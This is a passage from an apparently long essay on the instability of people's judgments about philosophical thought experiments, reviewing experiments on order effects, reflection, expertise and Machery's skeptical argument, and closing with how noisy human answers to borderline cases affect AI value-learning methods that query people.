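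This wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers, while a version of the disease problem affected both groups. Across all five stories, the average effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Replying to Schwitzgebel in the comments, Wiegmann acknowledged that the result for the shark story would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once, though he would bet that it would replicate. Horvath and Wiegmann allow that philosophers may have a real advantage with some biases, but philosophers would need experiments to learn which ones, and so when to trust their own expertise.

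In 2019 Guido Löhr found that philosophers answered different versions of the experience machine case more consistently than laypeople did, but still showed status quo bias. Training may make answers more consistent without reducing bias.

All of these studies compare philosophers with other people at one point in time, so any difference might have existed before the philosophers' training. Researchers at the University of Warsaw therefore followed 226 undergraduates, some studying philosophy and others cognitive science, for three and a half years. At the start of each semester, and once more after the program ended, the students judged the same ten thought experiments and rated their confidence.

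The largest changes came after the first semester, when the philosophy students had taken epistemology. They became much less willing to say that someone has knowledge in a Gettier case, where a person has good reasons for a belief that turns out to be true only by luck. They also became less willing to say that a driver knows he is seeing a barn when he is surrounded by fake barns. In both cases, they moved toward the standard view among philosophers. The course had covered both cases in detail. Their answers changed much less on Truetemp, another case about knowledge, which the course had not covered. Students whose first answers differed from the textbook view were no more likely than others to leave the study, so dropouts do not seem to explain the changes.

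If students had become better at judging cases in general, or even just cases about knowledge, their answers to Truetemp should have changed too. The researchers think it more likely that students adopted their teachers' views on particular cases. Such views can last, since a student who has learned the standard verdict can recall it instead of working out an answer. The shift in answers to the fake-barn case persisted for the rest of the study. But answers to Thomson's violinist, which asks whether a person must stay connected to a sick stranger to keep him alive, shifted during the ethics course, and that change had faded by the next semester.

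The Warsaw study has its own weaknesses. The cognitive science students also took some philosophy, and undergraduates may not yet have whatever skill professionals develop later. The study also tracked group averages, not how many individuals switched back and forth. Still, it offers a simple explanation of why philosophers can agree about famous cases and yet be as easily swayed as anyone else by a change in order or wording.

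### Time to think

Reflection might also steady people's answers. In the 2015 experiment, half of the participants read instructions to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other versions of each case and other ways of describing it, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They seem to have taken the instructions seriously, since they spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants.

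Reflection changed some answers. People who had reflected judged Drop more harshly, and only 39% of them gave both trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But reflection did not detectably reduce the effects of order or framing, in philosophers or in anyone else. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say this surprised them, and they are still inclined to think people with enough expertise would resist such influences.

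Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tested a related claim, which they call the reflection defense. Its supporters say that philosophers rely on considered judgments, while experiments record snap answers. If that is the problem, people who think harder should give different answers, closer to those of philosophers. Across five experiments with about 1,800 people, Kneer and colleagues tried four ways of making participants think harder:

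- they made some wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering;
- they promised some double pay for the "right" answer;
- they told some in advance that they would have to explain their answers;
- they had some solve a small mathematical puzzle first.

Philosophers largely agree about the cases, but other people do not. In one, Wanda reads the time from a station clock that stopped days ago but happens to show the right time. Philosophers generally deny that she knows the time, but many other people say she does. In another, Kate, who studied hard for a history exam, goes blank and hesitantly writes down the correct year of Queen Elizabeth's death. More than 80% of those who answered under ordinary conditions said she knew the year, but only about 30% of those asked whether she believed it said yes. Most philosophers hold that nobody can know something without believing it.

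The attempts to encourage reflection made almost no difference. In the first experiment on Wanda, promising money and asking for reasons seemed to bring people's answers slightly closer to those of philosophers, so Kneer and colleagues repeated those conditions with more people. In the repeat, both groups' answers were further from philosophers' than the control group's were, although only the effect of money was statistically significant. People who took longer of their own accord did not answer differently, and neither, on the whole, did people who said they enjoyed analytical thinking. The experiments could have missed small effects.

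Kneer and colleagues suggest that reflection mostly leads people to look for reasons for the answer they already have. People do correct themselves on arithmetic puzzles, where a little thought shows them their mistake, but someone who thinks that Wanda knows the time may find nothing to correct. People are also more ready to say that someone knew about a harmful side effect of his action than about a helpful one. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) challenges the view that this asymmetry comes from errors in judging the harmful version. Its experiments went further in helping participants notice possible errors, by presenting the harmful and helpful versions together and explaining the effect.

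Defenders of reflection can answer that a minute's delay is not enough for philosophical reflection. Antti Kauppinen holds that a considered judgment emerges only through dialogue, in which someone varies the examples, draws out implications and clears up misunderstandings. Kneer and colleagues accept that they did not test this, but object that philosophers seldom reach their own verdicts that way. Readers of Gettier's original cases, for example, judged them first and compared them with other cases afterward. This is a good objection to the claim that philosophical practice already has this safeguard, but it gives no reason to think that dialogue would fail if people tried it.

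Kneer and colleagues compared separate groups, so they could not tell whether reflection made any individual's answers more stable. Suppose that when people answer quickly, each has a 60% chance of saying that Wanda knows the time, regardless of what they said before. Suppose also that after careful thought, 60 people out of 100 always say that she knows and the other 40 always say that she doesn't. About 60% of each group would say that she knows, so comparing the groups would show no effect of reflection. But if each group answered again a month later, about 48 of every 100 quick responders would change their answer (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48), and none of the reflective ones would.

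Reflection could also make individuals less consistent without moving the average, if it reminded people of different considerations each time. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to answer quickly or after reflection, ask them again weeks later under the same instructions, and count how many switched. Zaller and Feldman did something close to this with political questions and found that people who had to stop and think were no more consistent a month later.

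### Learning from repeated choices

Consumers get a kind of practice that philosophers don't. Someone who buys a heavy stroller and has to carry it up the stairs every day learns something about how much weight matters to her. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, wanted to know which parts of such experience make preferences settle. In their main experiment, 84 students dealt with unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned, which counted toward the students' pay. The students began with one of four kinds of experience:

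- some only read descriptions of the noises;
- some read the descriptions and heard the noises;
- some made easy choices between two noises that were equally loud and long, one of which earned more points;
- some made hard choices, in which the noise that earned more was also louder.

Both groups of choosers heard the noises they picked. Everyone then made 45 hard choices among new noises and afterwards rated each noise. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often each student chose a noise over one they later rated higher.

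Students who had started by only hearing the noises contradicted their final ratings in 35% of their first nine choices and 21% of their last nine. Inconsistency also fell significantly among those who had started by reading descriptions or making easy choices, but not among those who had started with hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that the preferences of this last group had settled sooner. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the total number of contradictions did not differ significantly between the easy-choice and hard-choice groups.

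The result for confidence was clearer. Students expressed much stronger preferences in the later rounds if they had started with easy choices rather than hard ones, perhaps because they took the ease of the first task as a sign that they knew what they wanted. Confidence can therefore be a misleading sign of a settled judgment, since practice on easy cases can make people surer of themselves without making them any more consistent on hard ones.

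In another experiment, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all six models that had appeared. As the choices went on, the students decided faster and became more certain how much weight to give to price, size and power. They picked an oven that they later rated below one of the alternatives in 60% of the first six choices and 49% of the last six. The early choices were not much better than random ones, which would contradict the ratings about 67% of the time if no two ovens were rated equally. The later choices were also closer in time to the ratings, so they might have matched them better even if the students' preferences were still drifting.

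On a charitable reading, Hoeffler and Ariely found that people settle their preferences by facing trade-offs, roughly as defenders of the discovered preference hypothesis would expect. In 2008, however, On Amir and Jonathan Levav argued that repeated choice in one context may teach people a habit of choosing there, without giving them a preference that transfers to other contexts.

To distinguish a habit from a preference, a researcher has to change the set of options and see whether people still make the same trade-off. For example, a shopper might repeatedly choose between a small, cheap oven and a large, expensive one, while a third oven on display is as large as the second but costs even more. She buys the second every time because it clearly beats the third, and an observer would think she had a settled preference for size. If the shop removes the third oven, she can no longer choose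 this way, and she may discover that she has never decided how much extra space is worth. Asking her the same question again would make her habit look like a preference. Similarly, the results of the kidney studies could not be used to distinguish participants who had worked out their priorities from those who had simplified the task because they were tired.

Even a preference that transfers may have been settled by accident. In the noise auctions, groups that started from different arbitrary sums each came to agree on a price, but the prices were far apart. This may be acceptable if the question is only what someone wants, since there may be nothing more to get right than a ranking she can live with. Consistency is not enough when the question is whether an act is wrong or whether Wanda knows the time. The Warsaw students learned to deny that a driver surrounded by fake barns knows he is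 seeing a real one, but they might have held the opposite view just as steadily if their teachers had all taught it.

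## Whether far-fetched cases are worse than ordinary ones

People's judgments have wavered over ordinary matters, such as kidney patients and the price of wine, as well as over far-fetched cases. Critics of thought experiments often blame unstable answers on the strangeness of the cases, plausibly enough, since people have had no practice with runaway trolleys or thermometers in the head. But strange cases usually have other features that could explain the instability.

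### Unfamiliar, impossible, difficult and borderline

Four features in particular tend to occur together, although each can occur alone:

- A case is unfamiliar if people rarely meet or read about anything like it. The philosopher Herman Cappelen, in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, imagines a room with two pink elephants, an orange one and a grey one. Seven more orange elephants walk in. Hardly anyone has had to count orange elephants before, but there are obviously eight.
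- A case is physically impossible if it breaks the laws of nature. In "Sleeping Beauty", a fairy curses a baby because the parents didn't invite her to the christening. Most people have known the story since childhood, and nobody hesitates to say that she did wrong.
- A case is difficult if the answer takes a lot of working out. A will may have twenty clauses and three amendments, so that a lawyer needs an afternoon to decide whether the niece gets the house. There is nothing exotic about wills, and the lawyer may end up with a perfectly definite answer.
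- A case is close to a boundary if it only just falls under a concept or only just falls outside it. Is a man bald if he has lost half his hair? Everyone has met such men, and there is nothing to work out, but people could reasonably say either yes or no.

The Mr. Truetemp case is unfamiliar, but it may also be a borderline case of knowledge, so either feature could explain why people's answers about it waver.

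The kidney studies varied how evenly matched the patients were while keeping the kind of question the same. Very few experiments do the reverse and vary how familiar a case is while keeping its difficulty the same, so comparisons of strange and ordinary cases can easily mislead. Suppose people change 15% of their answers to borderline cases and 1% of their answers to clear ones, whether or not the cases are strange. If 8 of 10 strange cases are borderline, but only 2 of 10 ordinary ones are, people will change about 12% of their answers to the strange cases and 4% of their answers to the ordinary ones. Strangeness will seem to make answers less stable, but the gap comes entirely from the larger share of borderline cases.

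This kind of imbalance is likely because philosophers choose cases on which theories disagree, and people often disagree about those cases too. A fair test could present the same pairs of people in two settings. Some participants would decide which of two patients gets a kidney, and others would decide which of two colonists on Mars gets the last dose of a drug. The years of life to gain and the number of children to support would be the same in both settings. Each setting would include both lopsided and closely matched pairs, and participants would judge every pair several times. If answers about the colonists were less stable than answers about the patients, however closely the pairs were matched, strangeness would be the likely cause.

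### Confidence as a warning sign

In Jennifer Wright's 2010 experiments, the order of the cases affected people's answers about Charles and about Suzy's barn, but not their answers about Karen the chemist and Dave the coin-guesser. People were also more confident about Karen and Dave. In *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, Hawke and Schoonen (2020) take Wright's work to suggest that ordinary people can tell when their judgments about knowledge are unstable.

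According to Hawke and Schoonen, the philosopher Edouard Machery reads a later study by Wright as showing that low confidence predicts unstable judgments, but not that high confidence predicts stable ones. He is right to be careful, because Zaller and Feldman's respondents and Hoeffler and Ariely's students could be confident without being consistent. The pattern of order effects in Wright's experiments is also uncertain, since the larger replications only partly reproduced it.

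Even if the pattern is real, it is not evidence against strange cases in particular. The experiment included Karen and Dave because their cases are clear. People were unsure about Charles, whose rewired brain is bizarre, but also about Suzy, who only drives past a film set. Her case is probably closer than Karen's to the line between knowing and not knowing, and that alone could explain both the doubt and the instability.

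### More and less plausible dilemmas

Psychologists have varied realism more directly, mostly in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) suspect that the most popular of these dilemmas are unrealistic in three ways: people may not take them seriously, nothing like them happens in everyday life, and they may not engage the same mental processes as real moral problems. Researchers who rely on them could learn little beyond how people respond to trolley problems.

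*When skeptical, stick with the norm*, a 2019 paper, reports two experiments with 417 participants in all. Each dilemma had a plausible and an implausible version, with the same acts and the same stated consequences. People who read the implausible versions stuck to the rule against doing harm more often.

Readers of the two versions may have judged different cases, so a difference in their answers does not have to be instability. For example, someone may doubt that a man's body could stop a trolley. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it would, then pushing him takes one life and saves half a life on average, and she should refuse even if she cares only about the number of survivors. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, which presents a set of dilemmas based on historical events, adds that such dilemmas have no correct answer, so it is unclear which version gives the less biased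 judgments. Still, implausibility could make answers vary, because readers who do not believe a story's details will fill in their own guesses, which will differ between readers and perhaps from one day to the next.

Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022), in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, tested whether a realistic setting matters apart from such doubts. In January 2021, 140 people in France imagined running a hospital where they could save five patients only by taking a vital treatment from a sixth, who would die. Half read about taking oxygen during an outbreak of a new coronavirus, and the rest about taking antibiotics after a bacterium had contaminated the city's water. People rated the coronavirus story as more likely to happen in real life (5.3 against 4.4 on a six-point scale), but the two groups' answers to the moral questions did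 not differ significantly. In a second experiment, with 320 students, some versions guaranteed that the plan would save all five and ruled out every alternative. Students who read those versions were more inclined to go through with the plan, and the setting again made no difference.

So doubts about whether the act would work seem to matter more than how closely the setting resembles real life. But readers rated even the contaminated water as fairly believable, so the experiments compared a realistic case with a very realistic one and did not test an outlandish one.

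### A train, a game show and a real quiz

Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, gave each of 1,215 people one version of a problem built like Switch. In some versions, a runaway train threatened five people. In others, a ball was rolling across the board of a television game show toward the tokens of five contestants, who stood to lose either £10 or £200,000 each. Somebody could divert the train or the ball, harming one other person instead. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the believability of the train version 3.2 on average, and that of each game show version above 4.

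How believable people found their story was almost unrelated to how right they thought it was to intervene (a correlation of 0.06). But the setting did affect whether they thought it more right for someone already involved to intervene than for an onlooker. They thought it more right for a passenger on the train to intervene than for a bystander, but less right for a contestant in the game for £200,000 than for a member of the audience.

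Gold and colleagues then staged a real quiz at the University of Leicester with 202 participants. Once six players had won at least £10, the quiz stopped, and other participants learned that five of the winners were about to lose their money. Some of them could press a button that would save the five but make the sixth lose instead. More than three-quarters of those with a button pressed it. Among onlookers who took a side, 67% thought that a player should press it, but only 47% thought that a member of the audience should.

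In this respect, judgments about the real quiz resembled those about the imaginary train more than those about the imaginary game show. Gold and colleagues suggest that imagined deaths and real losses both stir people's feelings, while an imagined loss of £10 does not. The result is tentative because the 20-point difference was only just statistically significant, and ratings of how right or wrong it was to press the button did not depend on who pressed it. But it counts against the assumption that making a story more ordinary always brings people's answers closer to those they give about real events.

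Imagining an act also differs from doing it, even in ordinary cases. Carron and colleagues describe an experiment by Bostyn and others in which 84% of participants facing what they believed was a real choice chose to give one mouse a painful shock to spare five. Only 66% of those who considered the same choice hypothetically predicted that they would. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, civilians and military cadets in a simulation of remotely piloted aircraft showed the usual willingness to sacrifice one person for five, though people with more of a stake in a particular setting reacted differently.

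No one in these experiments answered the same question twice, so although the results show that a setting can change an answer, they do not show that strange settings make answers less stable. The closest evidence is Rehren's finding that answers to dilemmas are about as stable over time as answers to questionnaires about general principles. Of the six dilemmas that people judged again after a week, answers were most stable for Transplant, in which a patient is killed for his organs, though it is not the most ordinary of the six.

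### The dispute in ethics

Moral philosophers were arguing about outlandish examples long before these experiments. The British philosopher R. M. Hare often defended utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's interests, against invented cases in which it seems to require something terrible. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he replied that people acquire their moral intuitions through upbringing, and that these suit the situations they are likely to face. On this view, horror at a fantastic case may only mean that someone is applying a good rule for ordinary life to a situation it wasn't designed for.

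*How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?*, a 2011 paper by the philosopher Jakob Elster, distinguishes two objections to far-fetched cases. One is that moral principles are supposed to guide people in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant. The other is that people can't judge far-fetched cases well.

The objection about relevance depends on what the principle claims. A promise made to a talking dragon is irrelevant to the principle that people should generally keep their promises. But if a principle says that an act is right whenever it produces the most happiness, any possible act can test it, including acts that nobody will ever perform. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* points out that philosophers who strip away realistic detail do so on purpose, to examine a principle apart from everything else that influences a decision. In one of the trolley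 cases Frances Kamm uses to build moral theory, an agent saves five people by rotating a giant lazy Susan, which carries a sixth person into the path of the train.

The objection about ability is harder to answer. According to Gold and colleagues, James Woodward and John Allman hold that people learn to make reliable judgments through corrective feedback, which may come from other people's experience, from history or from similar cases. No one gets such feedback about Kamm's lazy Susan case, but it is scarce in ordinary ethics too. A man who lies to sell a car may find out that the buyer is angry, but not whether lying was wrong. If a lack of feedback ruled out judgments about Kamm's case, it could also rule out many everyday moral judgments that Woodward and Allman want to keep.

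### Machery's argument

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Machery turned worries like these into a general argument against judging theories by imagined cases. It covers knowledge, free will and personal identity as well as ethics. Dixon (2024), in *X-Phi within its proper bounds*, sets it out in five steps, which come to this:

1. Unreliable judgments are a very poor basis for belief.
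2. Most of the philosophical cases that experimenters have tested produce unreliable judgments.
3. If so, most philosophical cases probably produce unreliable judgments.
4. When most judgments of some kind are probably this poor, people should withhold judgments of that kind, unless they know that a particular one is an exception.
5. Philosophers should therefore withhold judgment about philosophical cases, apart from any that they know to produce reliable judgments.

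Machery trusts everyday judgments about knowledge and about right and wrong, and he denies that philosophers use a special faculty to judge thought experiments. He therefore has to explain why the same ability works in everyday life but fails in thought experiments. He argues that philosophical cases usually have at least one of three "disturbing characteristics".

Many philosophical cases are unusual, in that people seldom encounter or read about such situations. Many are also atypical, because they separate things that normally go together. Most contain narrative details that are irrelevant to the philosophical point but may influence the reader, and these details are hard to leave out of the story.

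Machery thinks that philosophers can't simply choose better cases. Suppose one theory holds that a good life is a pleasant one, and another that it is a life in which people get what they want. In everyday life, getting what one wants is usually pleasant, so the same lives are good according to both theories. To decide between them, a philosopher needs a case in which someone has the pleasure without the achievements, such as life in an experience machine. Machery compares this to physics, where scientists have to create the conditions under which two theories predict different things, because those conditions seldom occur in nature. A physicist's instruments may still work under such conditions, but Machery thinks that human judgment often fails in far-fetched cases.

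If Machery is right, many philosophical questions are unanswerable. Many philosophers want to know what knowledge or right action must be in every possible situation, not just in the ones that occur. He argues that they can establish such things only by using unusual and atypical cases.

### How bad are the tested cases?

Machery calls a judgment unreliable only if something irrelevant affects it so strongly that the combined answers from all conditions come close to an even split. Judgments about the disease problem would count as unreliable, since the answers to its two wordings together split almost evenly. But if 100% of one group and 70% of another said yes, the average would be 85%, and the judgment would not count as unreliable even though the groups differ by 30 points.

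Oddly, the test treats lasting disagreement between people the same as one person's wavering. Dixon cites unpublished work by Olivola and others in which men were about twice as likely as women to enter the experience machine, but each person in that study might never change their answer. Machery can reply that if there is one right answer, half of an evenly split population is still wrong. His argument is then about error, with instability as only part of the evidence.

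Some of the evidence has also weakened since Machery wrote. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, Knobe (2020) complained that philosophers were still theorizing about effects that later studies had failed to find. Three years later, the large replications of the Truetemp experiments failed to find another such effect. Order effects in trolley cases and framing effects in the disease problem remain. They support the claim that some tested cases produce unreliable judgments, but Machery's second step requires a stronger claim.

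Hawke and Schoonen argue this point using a Gettier case. Paul Jones's wife, Mary, is late home from work, so he calls a hospital and learns that a Mary Jones has come in after a car crash. That patient is a different woman with the same name, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital across town. Paul has good reason to believe that his wife is in a hospital, and his belief is true, but does he know it?

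Most people say that Paul doesn't know. In a study by Machery and others covering 23 countries and 16 languages, between 70% and 90% of participants denied that he knows, apart from one small group. In another study, 85% denied it, compared with 63% for a person who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Even if we treat these two cases as versions of one problem, the average is 74%, well above half. Hawke and Schoonen doubt that they are versions of one problem, because the hospital gave Paul accurate information about the wrong woman, while a stopped clock gives no information about the time.

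### Are the cases really special?

Cappelen uses the example of orange elephants to argue against the claim that unusual cases cause unreliable judgments. People can easily say that an orange elephant is running, sick, or small. Machery had anticipated this example and replied that the color is not "germane", since someone who is adding does not need to care whether she is adding chairs or pink elephants. Cappelen then asks how many of the elephants in the room are orange. People still answer correctly, even though the color is directly relevant to this question.

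Cappelen shows that unfamiliar objects are not a problem in themselves. People sort things by color and count them every day, and doing so with elephants takes no new skill. But Machery could revise his claim to say that a case might cause trouble when it calls for a kind of judgment people never practice, such as whether an implanted device can give someone knowledge. This version is more plausible but harder to defend, because Machery would have to show, for each sort of case, which everyday skill it requires and that the skill fails there. Cappelen objects that Machery makes sweeping claims about hundreds of thousands of philosophical works without examining many of them in detail.

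Hawke and Schoonen try to show that people can judge an important class of cases with skills they already practice. They split Paul's story in two. In one half, he hears about the wrong Mary Jones. People judge mix-ups like this all the time. For example, if Ann asks whether her friend Carol eats meat, and Bob answers about a different Carol, Ann hasn't learned anything about her friend. In the other half, a woman has a heart attack and goes to a hospital. The coincidence is rare, but each half is ordinary, and a reader can judge them one at a time and combine the verdicts.

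They answer the charge of atypicality in the same way. A belief held for good reasons is usually true, but people can still easily judge cases where it is false, as when a reliable friend makes an honest mistake. Narrative detail can influence everyday judgments too. Someone who likes both Sam and the *New York Times* may be a little too ready to say that Sam knows what she read there. Since Machery trusts everyday judgments in general, he can't reject a case just because some detail might have influenced the judgment about it.

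Machery anticipated that people would offer good cases as counterexamples. He says that he is describing a tendency in philosophers' cases, which a few exceptions do not change. By analogy, if some eggs of a brand carry *Salmonella*, sensible people stop eating that brand until they know which eggs are safe. Hawke and Schoonen reply that suspect eggs can sometimes be identified. When an insecticide was found in some Dutch eggs in 2017, the authorities could publish a list of the suspect ones because every Dutch egg has a number printed on it. Hawke and Schoonen think that philosophers can likewise tell an ordinary case, such as a mix-up at a hospital, from a far-fetched one about zombies or evil demons.

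They end up defending a narrower version of Machery's argument, on which philosophers should withhold judgment only about exotic cases, such as Truetemp, Switch and Transplant. The experimental results do not fit this version very well. Judgments about Transplant are comparatively steady, both over time and when the order of the cases changes. Judgments about Switch do shift with order, but Gold and colleagues note that something like Switch has happened on a railroad. And the stopped clock, which divides people more than Paul's story does, could hang in any station. Whether a case is exotic would therefore be a poor guide to whether judgments about it are unreliable.

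### How far does the argument reach?

Jennifer Nado has argued that broad attacks of this kind are self-defeating unless they target only a very limited range of judgments. Dixon develops this charge against Machery in detail. The first step of Machery's argument has to apply to all unreliable judgments, or it might not cover some judgments about thought experiments. But that makes it a claim about what all good judgments require, which is the sort of claim that Machery says philosophers cannot establish and that they usually support with imagined cases.

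Machery instead appeals to everyday examples. He says that nobody should decide what to believe by tossing a coin, and that someone who knows that most of the eggs in a pack are rotten should throw out the pack. Dixon answers with a singer who can name a note by ear 45% of the time, which is unreliable but still an impressive and rare ability. He also cites an experiment by John Turri in which Alvin, who is very bad at remembering directions, makes the correct turn to a pharmacy. Most participants (77%) said Alvin knew he should turn there. Machery has to account for this result if he trusts surveys about everyday cases.

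These examples undermine the first step as Machery worded it, but they don't show that anyone should rely on bad judgments. A musician who needed the right note would still check the singer's answer against a piano. And judgments don't become more reliable because an argument against them defeats itself. Dixon accepts that a narrower argument, covering only cases that have failed in experiments, might avoid the problem, but he thinks it would show only that philosophers should be careful. That warning is still useful to anyone who wants to treat a particular verdict as evidence.

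In a review of *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, Strohminger raises a related problem for Machery. He defines a "case" so broadly that his own judgments about what surveys show might count as judgments about cases, and so fall under his ban on such judgments. If he narrows the definition to illustrative examples, the ban affects much less of philosophy than he suggests, because many influential works hardly depend on examples. Strohminger also denies that philosophers need strange cases to learn what must be true. Someone who learns from chemistry that water is H₂O, and knows on other grounds that if water is H₂O then it must be H₂O, can conclude that water must be H₂O.

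### When there may be no right answer

Machery and most of his critics assume that each case has a correct answer, which people get either right or wrong. The philosopher Michael Strevens questions this in *The Reliability of Case Judgments*, a post on the Brains Blog. He suggests that a word refers to a category only if its users would probably apply it to everything in that category, and to nothing else, under ideal conditions. These conditions are clear thinking, plenty of time and all the evidence that the person would consider relevant.

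On this view, people who once called dolphins fish were mistaken, because learning more biology would have changed their minds. But if people keep wavering about a case however much they learn and however long they think, then according to Strevens there is no fact about whether it belongs to the category.

To compare the two views, imagine that 100 people judge whether Wanda knows the time after looking at a stopped clock that happened to be right at that moment. They split evenly, and when they answer again a month later, half of them switch. Machery would call their judgments unreliable and advise everyone to withhold judgment. Strevens would want to know what happens if the 100 people spend a year learning whatever might bear on the question, such as how memory works and what people use the word "know" for, and discuss it thoroughly.

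The people judging the case might all come to agree that Wanda doesn't know the time. If so, there was a fact about whether she knew, and Machery was right that their early answers were a poor guide to it. If they instead keep switching answers, Strevens would conclude that nothing settles whether Wanda knows, so the case can neither support nor refute a theory of knowledge. Machery could still say that there is an answer and that humans are permanently bad at finding it. More experiments could not decide between these two readings, because both fit the same behavior.

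The choice depends on whether Strevens is right about how words refer. He argues that if people could never find out what a word refers to, even when they knew everything there was to learn about the world, it would be a mystery how the word came to refer to it. This is fairly persuasive for "bald" and perhaps for "knows", but less so for "wrong", since many people believe that a whole society could keep misjudging an act however well informed it was. Strevens admits that his defense is partly circular, because he uses philosophical analysis to show that philosophical analysis works. He adds that scientists are in the same position when they rely on past experience to predict the future.

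Even on his view, existing findings do not prove that there are no facts. Participants in experiments on reflection had a minute or so to think, which is far from ideal conditions, and nobody has shown that any of the famous instabilities would survive a year of study. A third possibility is that each person would settle on a firm answer, but half would say that Wanda knows and half that she doesn't, perhaps because they mean slightly different things by "know".

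Better-informed judges or more time can help only if a case has a right answer. If it has none, anyone who needs a rule has to choose one, as a legislature does when it sets the voting age at 18.

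## What unstable answers do to a system that learns values from them

Value learning means training an AI system to infer what people want or approve of. Developers who use it usually hope to find a line that people already have in mind, whereas a legislature that sets the voting age at 18 knows it is choosing where to draw one. But some value learning methods concentrate the questions on cases where people's answers are least stable.

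### Asking where the rules disagree

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) explains the idea behind one such method with an old parable. In it, the US Army trains a neural network to tell photographs of Soviet tanks from photographs of American ones, and the network does remarkably well. Researchers then notice that all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under clouds, which means the network has been sorting the pictures by brightness.

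Two rules fit those photographs equally well, one about tanks and one about light. Taylor and her colleagues, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted systems to detect such ambiguities and consult a person about them. They called this problem inductive ambiguity identification. A simple version of the method has four steps:

1. The system keeps every rule that fits the examples it has seen.
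2. It searches for a case on which the remaining rules disagree.
3. It asks a person about that case.
4. It discards the rules that the answer contradicts, and returns to step 2.

The question in step 3 is a disambiguation query. In the parable, the system could ask about a photograph of an American tank in sunshine. Once a person labels the tank American, the system can discard the rule about brightness.

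Taylor and colleagues describe a strict form of this, called "Knows What It Knows" learning. The system classifies a case only if all the remaining rules agree about it, and otherwise reports the case as ambiguous so that a person can supply the correct label. Such a system makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of questions under certain conditions, one of which is that the right rule is in the collection from the start. In 2016, efficient algorithms of this kind existed only for simple collections of rules.

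The search in step 2 tends to lead toward boundaries. Suppose a system is learning the minimum age at which a parent would let a child stay home alone for an afternoon. The parent has said no for a child of 6 and yes for one of 16, so any minimum from 7 to 16 fits. The system asks about 11, and the parent says yes. It asks about 9, and the parent says no, so the next question is about 10. The system never asks about a child of 4 or 17, ages at which the parent would give the same answer every time.

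A program needs to ask far fewer questions if it asks about the cases it is least certain of. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, illustrates this with 400 points in two overlapping clusters. A program that learned from 30 randomly chosen points classified 70% of the rest correctly, while one that asked about the points it was least certain of reached 90% with the same number. But the comparison assumes that every answer is right, even for points close to the boundary between the clusters.

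Some disambiguation queries are easy for the person. A sunlit American tank is unlike anything in the network's training data, but anyone who knows tanks can identify it. Many early queries may be this easy, because the system still has crude rules to eliminate. Later, the remaining rules differ only on borderline cases. When the rules concern values, a case outside the system's experience may also be outside everyone else's. Machery thought philosophers could decide between rival theories only with unusual cases, because the theories agree about ordinary ones. A system that has to decide between rival rules faces the same difficulty.

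### Digits that nobody could read

Eric Baum and Kevin Lang had trouble with this approach in 1992. They had already successfully trained small neural networks with computer-generated queries, as they report in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. Those networks learned artificial functions, for which a computer can work out the right answer to any query. Baum and Lang then tried to teach a network to recognize handwritten digits, with people answering the queries.

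*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the algorithm's queries were typically about something like a blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people's answers were very inconsistent. According to Settles, many of the images contained no recognizable symbol at all.

Researchers have since avoided such images by choosing queries from real examples. A hastily written 5 can still look like a 7, but the person who wrote it knew which digit she meant, so there is a right answer to check against, which a generated blur lacks. Using real examples helps less with values, because a close choice between two kidney patients is realistic and yet there may be no one who knows the answer. Real examples also leave out the unfamiliar situations for which a developer might most want guidance.

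### What one wrong answer costs

Suppose that one of the system's rules matches a woman's usual answers perfectly, and that on the cases the system selects, each of her answers has a 15% chance of departing from her usual one. That is slightly above the rate for the controversial pairs in the larger experiment by Boerstler and colleagues. The right rule survives one query with probability 0.85 and ten queries with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. So the chance that the system wrongly discards it is

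1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%.

On the obvious pairs, people departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time. If she did so 1% of the time, the chance would be about 10%.

The developer may not notice the loss, because a large collection of rules will often include a wrong one that fits all ten answers, including the mistaken ones. If no rules were left, it would be clear that something was wrong.

The system could instead discard a rule only after four contradictions in ten answers. It would then lose the right rule 5% of the time, but wrong rules would survive more often. A rule that is wrong about five of the ten cases would survive 8% of the time, and one that is wrong about only two would survive 73% of the time. Late in the process, most of the remaining rules are of the second kind, and the queries are meant to separate them.

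Another option is to repeat each question and go with the majority. If each answer is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least three of five are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 6%.

At the woman's error rate of 15%, asking her each question five times and taking the majority answer would reduce the chance of losing the right rule over ten queries from 80% to about 24%, but she would have to answer 50 questions instead of 10. Near-ties need many more repeats. If she gives her less common answer 45% of the time, the majority of five answers is still wrong 41% of the time, and getting that down to 6% would take more than 200 repeats.

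### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Angluin and colleagues distinguish these independent errors from persistent ones, which repetition can't correct because asking again brings the same wrong answer. Persistent errors can occur when someone remembers her first answer and repeats it, which is one reason to leave days between repeats. Framing effects also cause persistent errors, and waiting doesn't prevent those.

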